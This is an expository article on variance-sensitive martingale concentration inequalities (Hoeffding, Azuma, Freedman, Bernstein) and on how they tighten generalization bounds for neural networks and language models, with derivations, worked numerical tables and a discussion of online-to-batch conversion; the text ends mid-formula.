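# Variance-sensitive concentration bounds: how Freedman-type martingale inequalities tighten generalization guarantees for neural networks

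## Generalization bounds and martingales

A generalization bound is a guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such bounds rely on concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. The inequality most textbooks start from, proved by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, uses no information about the spread of the averaged quantities except the interval they must stay in. David Freedman's 1975 inequality also uses their variance, and it covers quantities that depend on one another, as successive words in a text do. Inequalities of Freedman's type now give some of the sharpest guarantees for neural networks, including large language models.

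### Loss, risk and the gap

A language model is a neural network that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is the full list of tokens, often some 50,000 of them. The loss is the penalty for one prediction. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Every formula here uses natural logarithms, so the unit of loss is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0.69 nats if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats if it gave it a probability of one in a thousand.

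Write h for the network and x₁, …, xₘ for the m data points that trained it. Two averages matter.

empirical risk = (1/m) × the sum of the losses of h on x₁, …, xₘ

population risk = the expected loss of h on a fresh data point from the same source

We can compute the empirical risk from the training data, but computing the population risk would require the entire distribution the data were sampled from. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk, and a generalization bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with high probability.

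*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss on new text into three parts: the randomness of language, which no model can remove; the model's shortfall on its own training text; and the generalization gap. For language models trained for about one pass over their data, the gap tends to be tiny beside the other two parts. A theory of generalization has to explain why the gap is so small. But a small gap alone is little evidence that a model is good, since a network that gives every token the same probability has a gap of exactly zero and is useless.

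### One network, fixed in advance

Suppose somebody fixes h before drawing any data, and then draws m data points independently from the source. Suppose also that the loss has a range Δ, meaning that it can exceed its smallest possible value by Δ at most. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for any t > 0,

probability that (population risk ≥ empirical risk + t) ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²).

Call the right-hand side δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

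gap ≤ Δ √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012. Quadrupling the data halves it.

Almost all later results in the subject change one step of the following proof. Let Dᵢ be the population risk minus the loss on data point i, so that Dᵢ has mean zero and the gap is the average of the Dᵢ. For any λ > 0, the quantity exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₘ)) grows exponentially with the gap. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given level is at most its mean divided by that level, so it is enough to bound the mean of the exponential. Because the data points are independent, this mean is the product of the means of exp(λD₁), …, exp(λDₘ). Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of these means by exp(λ²Δ²/8). Choosing λ = 4t/Δ² gives the smallest bound, which is the inequality above.

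A language model's loss is unbounded, since the network may give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers bound the loss with prediction smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction.

### Choosing after looking at the data

Hoeffding's inequality is enough to give a generalization guarantee for a network from data held out of its training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives two reasons to want more than a held-out guarantee. Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training, which is a problem when labelled examples are scarce. A held-out guarantee also depends only on the score and the number of examples, so it reveals little about which properties of a network make it generalize.

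The inequality fails on the training data because training uses those data to choose h. Seldin (2026) gives an example in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Suppose there are 2n students, and each rule predicts from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2²ⁿ such rules, one for each way of assigning "even" and "odd" to the students. For any sample of n students, some rule is correct on all of them, so choosing that rule gives an empirical error of zero. But at least half the students were not in the sample, and the rule does no better than random guessing on them. Its population error is therefore at least one quarter, however large n is.

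Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of those rules individually. But each rule has a small chance of scoring much better on the sample than it would on new data, and with 2²ⁿ rules, some are certain to. Picking the rule with the best score means picking one of these. The proof does not cover the chosen rule, because each of its losses depends on the whole sample through the choice, so the losses are no longer independent.

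The fix is to require the inequality to hold for all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the inequality fails for each of M candidates with probability at most δ/M, the chance that it fails for any of them is at most δ. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ), which grows slowly with M. But the birthday rules have M = 2²ⁿ, so the limit on the gap is above 0.83, which is correct but too large to be useful.

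Nothing forces the candidates to have equal shares of δ. Give each network h a weight P(h), fix the weights before seeing the data, and let them add up to at most 1. P is called a prior. Now choose a separate margin t(h) for each network, so that its failure probability is exactly its share:

exp(−2m t(h)²/Δ²) = P(h) δ.

Solving for t(h) gives

t(h) = Δ √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) ).

The probability that any network at all exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of P(h)δ over all h, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network at once,

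gap ≤ Δ √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) ).

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from exactly this inequality. They also point out that the restriction to a list of candidates costs nothing in practice: a computer stores each weight with finite precision, so any network it can hold is one of finitely many. (Priors over continuous weights need a different argument.)

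The inequality covers all networks simultaneously, so it holds for h however h was chosen. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this property in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They train a large, flexible model, transfer its skill to a version with very few adjustable parameters, and apply the bound only to the small version. Only the prior must be independent of the data. It need not reflect anyone's beliefs, because a badly chosen prior weakens the bound without invalidating it.

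The bound depends on the prior weight of the network that training found, not on how many other networks training might have found. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses bounds of this kind to argue that a huge, flexible set of candidates does no harm if it comes with a soft preference for simple ones. Some researchers doubt that simplicity explains the success of networks with more parameters than data, but they do not dispute the inequality.

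### Probabilities as code lengths

Which prior should one choose? Information theory offers a natural answer, because every code for describing networks is also a prior.

A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each codeword stops. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and summing 2^(−length) over them gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Kraft's inequality states that this sum is at most 1 for any prefix-free code, and the union bound requires nothing more of P. Conversely, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any probability distribution yields a code whose lengths are the negative logarithms of the probabilities, optimal to within one bit.

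Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data and set P(h) = exp(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of the description of h in nats. Then log 1/P(h) is L(h), so a network with a short description has a small bound. Intuitively, at most 2ᵏ networks can have a description of k bits, so if k is small, it is very unlikely that one of them would fit a large dataset by chance.

In practice, a researcher compresses the network into a file and counts the bits. Nothing in a file marks where it ends, so a prefix-free version must also encode the length, but this adds little: with the code that Lamb and colleagues use, a million-bit file needs 28 more bits. Trying K settings and keeping the best adds about log₂ K bits to record which one was chosen. The length of the shortest program that produces the network is not computable, but any description a researcher writes down gives an upper limit on it, so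 the bound stays valid.

It is convenient to put the whole price of selection into one number, the complexity

C = (L(h) + log 1/δ) / m,

so that the bound becomes gap ≤ Δ√(C/2). Some inequalities need a slightly larger confidence term than log 1/δ. It hardly matters, because log 1/δ is about 3 nats for δ = 0.05 while L(h) for a language model can run into the millions or billions. C is in effect the number of nats it takes to describe the network, per data point.

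### When a bound is vacuous

A generalization bound can be true but vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no better performance than uniform guessing. For a next-token predictor with a vocabulary of V tokens, a bound is vacuous if its upper limit on the population risk is log V or more. A network can achieve a loss of log V on every token of every text without training, by assigning equal probability to all V tokens. With V = 50,000, this loss is 10.8 nats.

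Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for two versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They treated each document as one data point, with a loss equal to the average loss of its tokens. For the version trained in the ordinary way, the bound is 49 nats per token, more than four times the loss from guessing, while the loss on held-out text is 3.0 nats. They trained the other version under severe restrictions so that it would compress well. Its shorter description gives it a non-vacuous bound of 8.4 nats, but its held-out loss is 7.3 nats and the text it writes is often ungrammatical.

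Part of the trouble is that m is small. Documents are the natural data points because one can draw them independently, but Finzi and colleagues count hundreds of times more parameters than training documents in modern language models, and C is correspondingly large. Counting tokens instead would make m thousands of times larger, but the tokens of a text are not independent, and the proof of Hoeffding's inequality used independence to turn the mean of a product into a product of means.

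### Tokens that depend on one another

A weaker condition is enough. As an example, a source produces texts of two tokens. The first is "heavy" or "light", with equal probability. After "heavy" comes "rain" with probability 0.9 and "snow" with probability 0.1. After "light", "rain" and "snow" are equally likely. A crude network, fixed in advance, gives each first token a probability of one half, and then gives "rain" 0.8 and "snow" 0.2, whatever the first token was.

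A filtration is the growing record of what is known after each observation. Here it has three stages: nothing, then the first token, then both. The conditional mean of a loss is its expected value given the record just before the token appears. Subtract the loss from its conditional mean and the result is a martingale difference, a quantity whose expected value, given everything seen before it, is zero. For the first token the loss is 0.69 nats either way, so the difference is always zero. For the second token:

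| First token | Second token | True probability | Loss (nats) | Conditional mean | Martingale difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | rain | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.14 |
| heavy | snow | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.36 | −1.25 |
| light | rain | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.92 | +0.69 |
| light | snow | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.92 | −0.69 |

The differences in the last column depend on the past, since the first token determines which values are possible. But their probability-weighted average is zero after both "heavy" and "light". The running total of such differences is a martingale, a model of a fair game in which the expected gain from the next round is zero, whatever has happened so far.

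That is enough to repair the proof. We again bound the mean of the product exp(λD₁) × … × exp(λDₘ), where the D's are now martingale differences. Given the record just before the last token, every factor except the last is known, and the last has a conditional mean of at most exp(λ²Δ²/8) by the same lemma as before. We replace the last factor with this bound, step back one token, and repeat until no factors remain. The result is Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's but does not need independence. The union bound over networks then applies unchanged.

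The guarantee now covers a different quantity, the tokenwise risk, which is the expected loss when each token is redrawn while its preceding context stays as it was in the training data. The tokenwise risk is the average conditional mean, so the average of the martingale differences is the tokenwise risk minus the empirical risk. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to count the roughly nine billion tokens of a standard web corpus as data points, but its guarantee does not cover new contexts.

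### What the range leaves out

The constant Δ²/8 in Hoeffding's lemma is half of Δ²/4, the largest possible variance of a quantity confined to an interval of length Δ. The quantity reaches this variance only when it sits at each end of the interval half the time. Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities thus treat every loss as if it took its best and worst possible values with equal probability.

In the example, the second loss has a range of 1.39 nats, so its variance can be at most 0.48. After "light", the conditional variance (the variance given the record so far) equals this maximum. After "heavy", it is 0.17, about a third as much, because the source is more predictable. The formula treats both cases the same.

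The worst-case variance occurs when a loss is at the top of its range half the time and at the bottom the other half. The losses of real language models are far from this. Finzi and colleagues put a typical empirical risk at around 2 nats per token, with a range of 11 nats or more, and a loss that averages 2 nats cannot equal 11 half the time. Freedman's inequality gives a tighter guarantee by using the conditional variance instead of the worst-case variance, and keeps the range only in a smaller term.

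## Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities compared

For a network fixed in advance and a text of m tokens, Dᵢ is again the conditional mean of the loss on token i minus the loss itself, and Sₖ = D₁ + … + Dₖ. Then Sₘ/m is the tokenwise risk minus the empirical risk, the gap that a token-level bound has to limit. Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities both apply to the martingale Sₖ.

Suppose every loss lies in an interval of length Δ. Azuma's inequality gives, for any x > 0,

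probability that (Sₘ ≥ x) ≤ exp(−2x² / (mΔ²)).

Azuma's inequality is named after Kazuoki Azuma, who published it in 1967, although Hoeffding had remarked in 1963 that his own proof extends to martingale differences. Many papers use a form weaker than the interval form. For instance, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states it for steps between −c and c, with exponent −x²/(2mc²). A loss in an interval of length Δ can produce steps of size almost Δ, so c has to be Δ, and the resulting bound on the gap is twice as large as the interval form gives. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (2026) keeps the interval form and applies it to the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. A fair comparison with Freedman's inequality also has to start from the interval form, because otherwise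 up to a factor of two of the apparent gain comes from using the weaker form of Azuma's inequality.

Now write vᵢ for the conditional variance of the loss on token i, and Wₖ = v₁ + … + vₖ for the variance accumulated over the first k tokens. Suppose also that no step Dᵢ exceeds R. Freedman (1975), in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, proved an inequality that uses both Wₖ and R. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, states it in this form: for any x > 0 and σ² > 0,

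probability that (Sₖ ≥ x and Wₖ ≤ σ² for some k) ≤ exp(−x² / (2σ² + 2Rx/3)).

A step is positive when the loss is below its conditional mean, so R bounds how far below that mean a loss can fall. R is never more than Δ, which is a safe value to use when no smaller bound is known.

The condition Wₖ ≤ σ² is needed because the accumulated variance is random. In the two-token example, a text that begins with "heavy" adds 0.17 to the total and one that begins with "light" adds 0.48, so two samples of the same size can have different values of W. The inequality bounds the probability that the sum grows large while the accumulated variance stays at or below σ². It does not bound the probability that both are large. If W can never exceed σ², the condition always holds and we can drop it.

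Freedman measures time by W, the variance a martingale has accumulated. The number of steps needed to reach a given height can differ widely between martingales, but the variance accumulated on the way has almost the same distribution as for Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

### The proof

Freedman's inequality is proved in the same way as Hoeffding's, by exponentiating the sum and bounding the mean of the exponential, but the bound on each factor contains the conditional variance.

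Start with a single token. The fraction (eʸ − 1 − y)/y² increases with y. (It equals the integral of (1 − s)e^(sy) over s from 0 to 1, and e^(sy) increases with y for every positive s.) Fix λ > 0. Since λDₖ is at most λR, the fraction at y = λDₖ is at most the fraction at y = λR. Multiplying by (λDₖ)² gives

exp(λDₖ) ≤ 1 + λDₖ + g(λ)Dₖ², where g(λ) = (exp(λR) − 1 − λR) / R².

Take the mean of both sides, given the record just before token k. The middle term vanishes, because a martingale difference has conditional mean zero, and the mean of Dₖ² is vₖ. Since 1 + y ≤ eʸ for every y,

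conditional mean of exp(λDₖ) ≤ exp(g(λ)vₖ).

Next, subtract a penalty for variance from the exponent and follow the result through the text:

Mₖ = exp(λSₖ − g(λ)Wₖ), with M₀ = 1.

Token k multiplies M by exp(λDₖ − g(λ)vₖ). The record before token k determines vₖ, so the penalty g(λ)vₖ is constant when we condition on that record, and by the inequality above the factor has a conditional mean of at most 1. The expected next value of M, given the record so far, is therefore at most its current value, which makes M a supermartingale.

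The third step is an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and leaves the table as soon as their wealth reaches a. No rule for leaving can make an unfavourable game favourable, so the gambler's mean final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches a with probability p, that mean is at least a times p, so p is at most 1/a. *Proof of the mother theorem* (Ramdas, 2018) describes the result as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once.

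Suppose now that at some token k the sum has reached x while Wₖ is still at most σ². Then Mₖ is at least exp(λx − g(λ)σ²), and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most

exp(−λx + g(λ)σ²).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can take the best one, λ = log(1 + Rx/σ²)/R. Substituting it gives

exp(−(σ²/R²) · b(Rx/σ²)), where b(u) = (1 + u) log(1 + u) − u.

The last step gives a simpler but looser bound. Tropp compares derivatives to show that b(u) ≥ (u²/2)/(1 + u/3). Replacing b(u) with this lower bound makes the exponent −x²/(2σ² + 2Rx/3), which gives Freedman's inequality.

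Because Ville's inequality covers all times, the result holds simultaneously for every k from 1 to m without weakening the bound. The blog post *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality*, which gives a full elementary proof, notes that some papers miss this and loosen their bounds with a second union bound over time.

The same argument has a variant without a ceiling on the variance. Apply Ville's inequality with a = 1/δ and take logarithms: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k,

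Sₖ ≤ (g(λ)/λ) Wₖ + log(1/δ)/λ.

Here Wₖ is the variance that actually accumulated. But λ must be fixed before the data arrive, and the best λ depends on how large W turns out to be. Trying K values of λ and keeping the best result adds log K to log(1/δ), by the union bound.

### Where Azuma's proof loses the variance

Azuma's proof follows the same steps with a different penalty. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the conditional mean of exp(λDₖ) by exp(λ²Δ²/8), so exp(λSₖ − kλ²Δ²/8) is also a supermartingale. *Information on trajectories* (2026) presents both proofs as using one exponential process, with a penalty based on the range of the steps for Azuma and on their conditional variance for Freedman.

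The proof of Hoeffding's lemma discards the variance when it bounds a second derivative. Let K(λ) be the logarithm of the conditional mean of exp(λD). Then K(0) = 0, and K′(0) = 0 because D has mean zero. The second derivative K″(λ) is the variance of D after we reweight each outcome in proportion to exp(λD), so K″(0) is the conditional variance. Reweighting cannot take D outside its interval, so Hoeffding's lemma replaces K″(λ) for every λ by Δ²/4, the largest variance possible on an interval of length Δ. Integrating twice gives K(λ) ≤ λ²Δ²/8.

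When λ is small, Freedman's penalty g(λ)v is close to λ²v/2, so Azuma's penalty is about Δ²/(4v) times Freedman's. In the two-token example, this factor is 2.8 after "heavy" and 1 after "light".

Text contains many tokens at which the factor would be very large. In an experiment in *Information on trajectories*, 2,000 copies of a small language model completed the same passage. At one point 1,932 of them chose "soft" and 44 chose "easy", while every copy still on the common path produced the words "of" and "is". This shows the variability of the model's text, not of human writing, but written English also has stretches where the next word is nearly certain. In those stretches, the conditional variance of the loss is near zero while its range stays the same.

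### The versions for independent data

If the data points are independent, vᵢ does not depend on the past, so W is a fixed number. In this case, Freedman's inequality reduces to one that Sergei Bernstein proved several decades earlier, and the sharper expression with b(u), from just before the last step of the proof, becomes the inequality that George Bennett proved in 1962. Bennett's inequality is always at least as strong as Bernstein's, but it cannot be solved for x with elementary functions, so most papers quote Bernstein's form.

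Suppose an image classifier errs on 1 percent of images. Its loss is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.0099, compared with the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. For 10,000 independent data points and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality limits the gap to 0.0026, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.012 in the previous section. However, the Bernstein calculation uses the true error rate, which the bound is supposed to find.

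### From a probability to a limit on the gap

To turn Freedman's inequality into a generalization bound, set its right-hand side equal to δ and solve for x. This gives the quadratic equation

x² − (2/3)R log(1/δ) x − 2σ² log(1/δ) = 0.

Its positive root is at most √(2σ² log(1/δ)) + (2/3)R log(1/δ). Now divide by m, write v = σ²/m for the average conditional variance, and use the union bound to replace log(1/δ) with L(h) + log(1/δ), which is mC. For every network whose average conditional variance is at most v, the result is

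gap ≤ √(2vC) + (2/3)RC.

Azuma's inequality gives Δ√(C/2) in the same notation.

The first term depends on the variance and grows with the square root of C, while the second depends on the range and grows in proportion to C. The variance term is larger when C is below 4.5v/R², and the range term is larger above that. Tropp describes the same change in terms of probabilities. Close to the mean, the tail falls off like that of a normal distribution whose width depends on the accumulated variance. Further out it falls off more slowly, like that of a Poisson distribution on a scale set by R.

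The range term is necessary because a small variance does not rule out rare large steps. For example, a step that is +9.9 with probability 0.01 and −0.1 otherwise has mean zero and variance about 1, but almost all of that variance comes from the one step in a hundred that is large. A sum of such steps is large when it contains more large steps than expected. The number of large steps is close to a Poisson variable, whose upper tail is heavier than that of a normal distribution with the same variance.

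If the variance has its largest possible value, Δ²/4, the first term of Freedman's bound is √(2 · Δ²/4 · C) = Δ√(C/2), which equals Azuma's bound. Freedman's bound is then looser because it also includes a range term.

### A worked example

Suppose the range is 10 nats, so Δ = R = 10, the average conditional variance is v = 1, and there are a million observations. For one network fixed in advance and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is 4.6 and C is 0.0000046. Azuma's inequality gives a bound of 10 × √0.0000023 = 0.015. Freedman's gives √0.0000092 = 0.0030 from the variance and 0.00003 from the range, about 0.003 in total.

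If the network is chosen after looking at the data, the bound also depends on the code length. The second column of the table gives the file size that produces each value of C at a million observations.

| C | Description of the network | Azuma | Freedman: variance term | Freedman: range term | Freedman: total | Azuma ÷ Freedman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000046 | none, fixed in advance | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 4.9 |
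| 0.001 | 180 bytes | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 kilobytes | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 18 kilobytes | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.72 | 130 kilobytes | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The gain from Freedman's inequality is largest when C is tiny, where it approaches a factor of Δ/(2√v) = 5. At C = 0.1 the gain has fallen to a factor of two, and the range term makes up more than half of Freedman's total. At C = 0.72 both inequalities give a limit of 6 nats, which is of little use for a loss that spans 10.

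The gain does shrink as C grows, but more slowly than the table suggests, because the formula √(2vC) + (2/3)RC is rounded upward several times in its derivation, and the rounding matters most when C is large. At C = 0.1 the formula gives 1.11, while solving the quadratic exactly gives 0.89. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* inverts an earlier line of the proof and gets a factor of 1/3 on the range term instead of the usual 2/3, which lowers the limit to 0.78. Solving the expression with b(u) numerically gives 0.72. At C = 0.72, where the table shows a tie, the numerical solution is 2.9 against Azuma's 6.0.

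Looser constants can erase Freedman's gain over Azuma. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the factor 2/3, as do many other papers. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Freedman's inequality with 2Rx in the denominator instead of the sharper 2Rx/3. Both versions are correct, but at C = 0.1 the looser one gives 2.10 even when we solve its quadratic exactly, barely below Azuma's 2.24. Asymptotic notation hides such constants in proofs about convergence rates, but they can determine which inequality to use when evaluating a bound for a particular network.

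### The variance is unknown

The example assumed that v = 1, but we can't compute v for a real network and a real text. The conditional variance of a loss is an average over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their true probabilities, and the training text contains only the token that did. We could fill in the column of conditional means in the two-token example because we had invented the source. A long context usually occurs only once in a corpus, and we can't estimate a variance from a single draw.

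Replacing the unknown variance with its largest possible value, Δ²/4, is valid but gives Azuma's bound plus a range term. A somewhat better substitute uses the mean. If a loss lies between 0 and Δ, its square is at most Δ times the loss, so its variance is at most Δ times its mean. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) combines this fact with Freedman's inequality to remove error terms that came from using Azuma's in an earlier analysis. The mean is also unknown, because it is the quantity we want to bound, but it appears on both sides of the inequality, so we can solve for it.

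Bounding the variance by Δ times the mean loss helps more when the loss is closer to zero. For the classifier with a 1 percent error rate, it replaces a variance of 0.25 with 0.01. For a language model with a mean loss of 2 nats on a range of 10, it replaces 25 with 20. A sharper version, mean × (Δ − mean), gives 16, which lowers Azuma's bound by at most a fifth. Because language is random, even a very good model's loss stays well above zero.

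An assumption about the source can also make the variance small, as in Kim's (2026) *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*. While a language model writes, it keeps a cache of internal vectors for the earlier tokens, and Kim asks how few bits per token a compressed cache needs. Kim divides a text of n tokens into blocks of B tokens and tracks the bits that a compression scheme spends on each block beyond the theoretical minimum. The excess for one block, minus its conditional mean, is a martingale difference.

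The excess can vary over a range proportional to B, so Azuma's inequality limits the average fluctuation per token to order √(B/n). If a token's influence on later text fades with distance like distance^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the excesses within a block partly cancel. The variance of a block then grows like B^(2−α) instead of B², and Freedman's inequality tightens the limit to order √(B^(1−α)/n). With Kim's choice of B, the overhead shrinks like n^(−α/(2(α+1))) under Azuma's inequality and like n^(−α/(α+1)) under Freedman's, so the exponent doubles. Kim measured an exponent of 0.44 for prose from books on a model with half a billion parameters. If we use that value for α and ignore logarithmic factors, halving the overhead takes about 93 times as much text under Azuma's inequality and about 10 times as much under Freedman's.

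Kim calls the argument heuristic and the faster rate a conjecture. The weak point is the variance. The measured exponent describes how little the model's predictions change when it loses its older context, but the faster rate requires the influence of early tokens on later text to fade. Kim shows with an example that the first does not imply the second. A source produces either 010101… or 101010… with equal probability. The last token is enough to predict the next one, so losing the older context doesn't change the predictions, yet the first token determines the entire text.

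For a trained network, the remaining option is to estimate the variance from the training losses. *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications* (2013) proves a relative of Freedman's inequality that uses the obvious estimate, the sum of the squared steps D₁² + … + Dₖ², in place of Wₖ. This sum involves only the tokens that actually occurred, but it can't be computed from the losses alone, because each Dᵢ is the difference between a loss and its conditional mean, which is as unknown as the variance.

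## Bounds from losses recorded during training

A single pass of training can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on a code length. Suppose a learner starts with a network h₀, records its loss on the first data point, and only then updates the network to h₁. It records the loss of h₁ on the second data point, updates again, and continues to the end of the data. This is called online learning, and an online-to-batch conversion turns the recorded losses into a guarantee for fresh data. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) traces the idea to work by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 on learners that make a limited number of mistakes.

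When data point t arrives, the network hₜ₋₁ depends only on earlier points. If the data points are independent, the conditional mean of the recorded loss is therefore the population risk of hₜ₋₁, and the risk minus the recorded loss is a martingale difference. The networks keep changing, and they depend on the data, but each one meets its data point for the first time. Write

A = the average recorded loss,

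r = the average population risk of h₀, …, hₘ₋₁.

Then r − A is an average of martingale differences, and we can bound it without a union bound over networks. The complexity is C = log(1/δ)/m, the same as for one network fixed in advance.

Memorization can also be detected from the recorded loss. A learner that memorizes students' birthdays ends with zero training error, but it guesses wrong about half the time when it first sees each student, so A is about one half.

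*On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile) proves a bound of this kind for arbitrary online learners. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is r ≤ A + √(2C). It uses the weaker form of Azuma's inequality, and the interval form halves the second term to √(C/2).

Without the code length, even Azuma's inequality gives a very tight bound. For nine billion tokens, a range of 11 nats and δ = 0.05, a language model's average recorded loss lies within 0.0002 nats of the average tokenwise risk of the networks produced during training. The argument works only for the first pass through the data, because on a second pass the network has already trained on the data points used to test it.

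### Small losses have small variance

Variance matters more when there is less data or the losses are close to zero. The variance of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most its mean. Here the mean is the current network's risk, so the variance accumulated over the whole run is at most m times r.

We can put this into the version of Freedman's inequality that has no ceiling on the variance. With R = 1 and λ fixed in advance, it gives

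r − A ≤ (g(λ)/λ) r + C/λ.

With λ = 1/2, solving for r gives

r ≤ 1.43A + 2.85C.

If every recorded loss is zero, the bound on r shrinks as 1/m, whereas Azuma's shrinks only as 1/√m. The first bound doesn't require knowing the variance in advance, because a small recorded loss is evidence that the variance was small.

Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, which appeared at a conference in 2005 and in a journal in 2008, took a slightly different route. They used the version of Freedman's inequality with a ceiling σ², and since the accumulated variance is random, they needed a ceiling for every value it might take. So they divided the possible values into steps of length one and applied the inequality once per step, giving the step that starts at s a failure probability of at most δ/((s+1)(s+3)). These probabilities add up to less than δ. The cost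 of not knowing the variance then grows with the logarithm of the variance that accumulated, and not with the logarithm of m. Replacing the variance with m times r and solving gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

r ≤ A + 2√(Aℓ/m) + 36ℓ/m, where ℓ = log((mA + 3)/δ).

If the total recorded loss mA stays bounded as the data grow, the gap shrinks like 1/m. Otherwise the middle term dominates and the gap shrinks like √(A log(m)/m).

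The constant 36 loosens the bound considerably at moderate sample sizes. The table gives the limit on r − A for δ = 0.05. The last column uses Freedman's inequality with ten values of λ (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/512) and adds log 10 to log(1/δ) to account for choosing among them.

| Data points | Average recorded loss | Azuma, interval form | Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile | Freedman, ten values of λ |
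|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0147 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0122 | 0.0330 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.00122 | 0.00015 | 0.000015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00122 | 0.00114 | 0.00033 |

With 10,000 data points, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's bound is looser than Azuma's, although it is derived from a tighter inequality. With a million data points and a 1 percent error rate, it is only slightly tighter than Azuma's.

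Bercu and Touati (2019), in *New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales*, criticize the same constant. They point out that for δ = 0.2 the bound is uninformative below about 98 data points, and that at 100 data points with zero recorded loss it is 0.975. Their own bound, which combines the conditional variances with the squared steps, has a formula that gives 0.115 in that case, though they print 0.220. The interval form of Azuma's inequality gives 0.090, which is better than either bound. They also incorrectly claim that their bound is always sharper than Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's. With zero recorded loss on m data points, their bound shrinks like 1/√m, and at a million data points it is about 0.001, ten times Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's.

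Peel, Anthoine and Ralaivola's *Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Martingales* (2013) replaces the conditional variance with an estimate computed from the data. They report theoretical and experimental evidence that the resulting bound on r is tighter than Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's 2008 bound. This does not by itself show that measuring the variance helped, because in the table Freedman's inequality is tighter than the 2008 bound by a factor of three to ten without any variance estimate. Peel's thesis of the same year, *Stochastic tracking algorithms and empirical concentration inequalities for statistical learning*, applies such bounds to all online learners.

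The argument from small losses gains little for language models, because the randomness of text keeps their losses well above zero.

### Subtracting the loss of the best parameters

One way to handle the randomness of the data is to compare a learner's loss with that of the best available parameters instead of with zero. *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms* (Kakade and Tewari, 2008) does this for losses that are strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that they curve upward at least as fast as a quadratic function with curvature ν. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move.

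The excess risk of parameters w is their population risk minus that of w*, the parameters with the lowest population risk. Kakade and Tewari apply Freedman's inequality to the difference between the losses of the current parameters and w* on the same data point. An unusually hard data point raises both losses, so much of its effect cancels in the difference.

The conditional variance of the difference is at most its mean square, and hence at most L² times the squared distance from w to w*. Strong convexity limits that squared distance to 4/ν times the excess risk, since parameters far from the minimum must have a noticeably higher risk. Together,

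conditional variance ≤ (4L²/ν) × excess risk.

As the learner approaches w*, the variance of the difference goes to zero, even if the loss itself remains large and noisy.

The bound also involves the regret, which is the learner's total recorded loss minus the total loss of the best single choice of parameters in hindsight. If losses lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − 4 log(m) δ,

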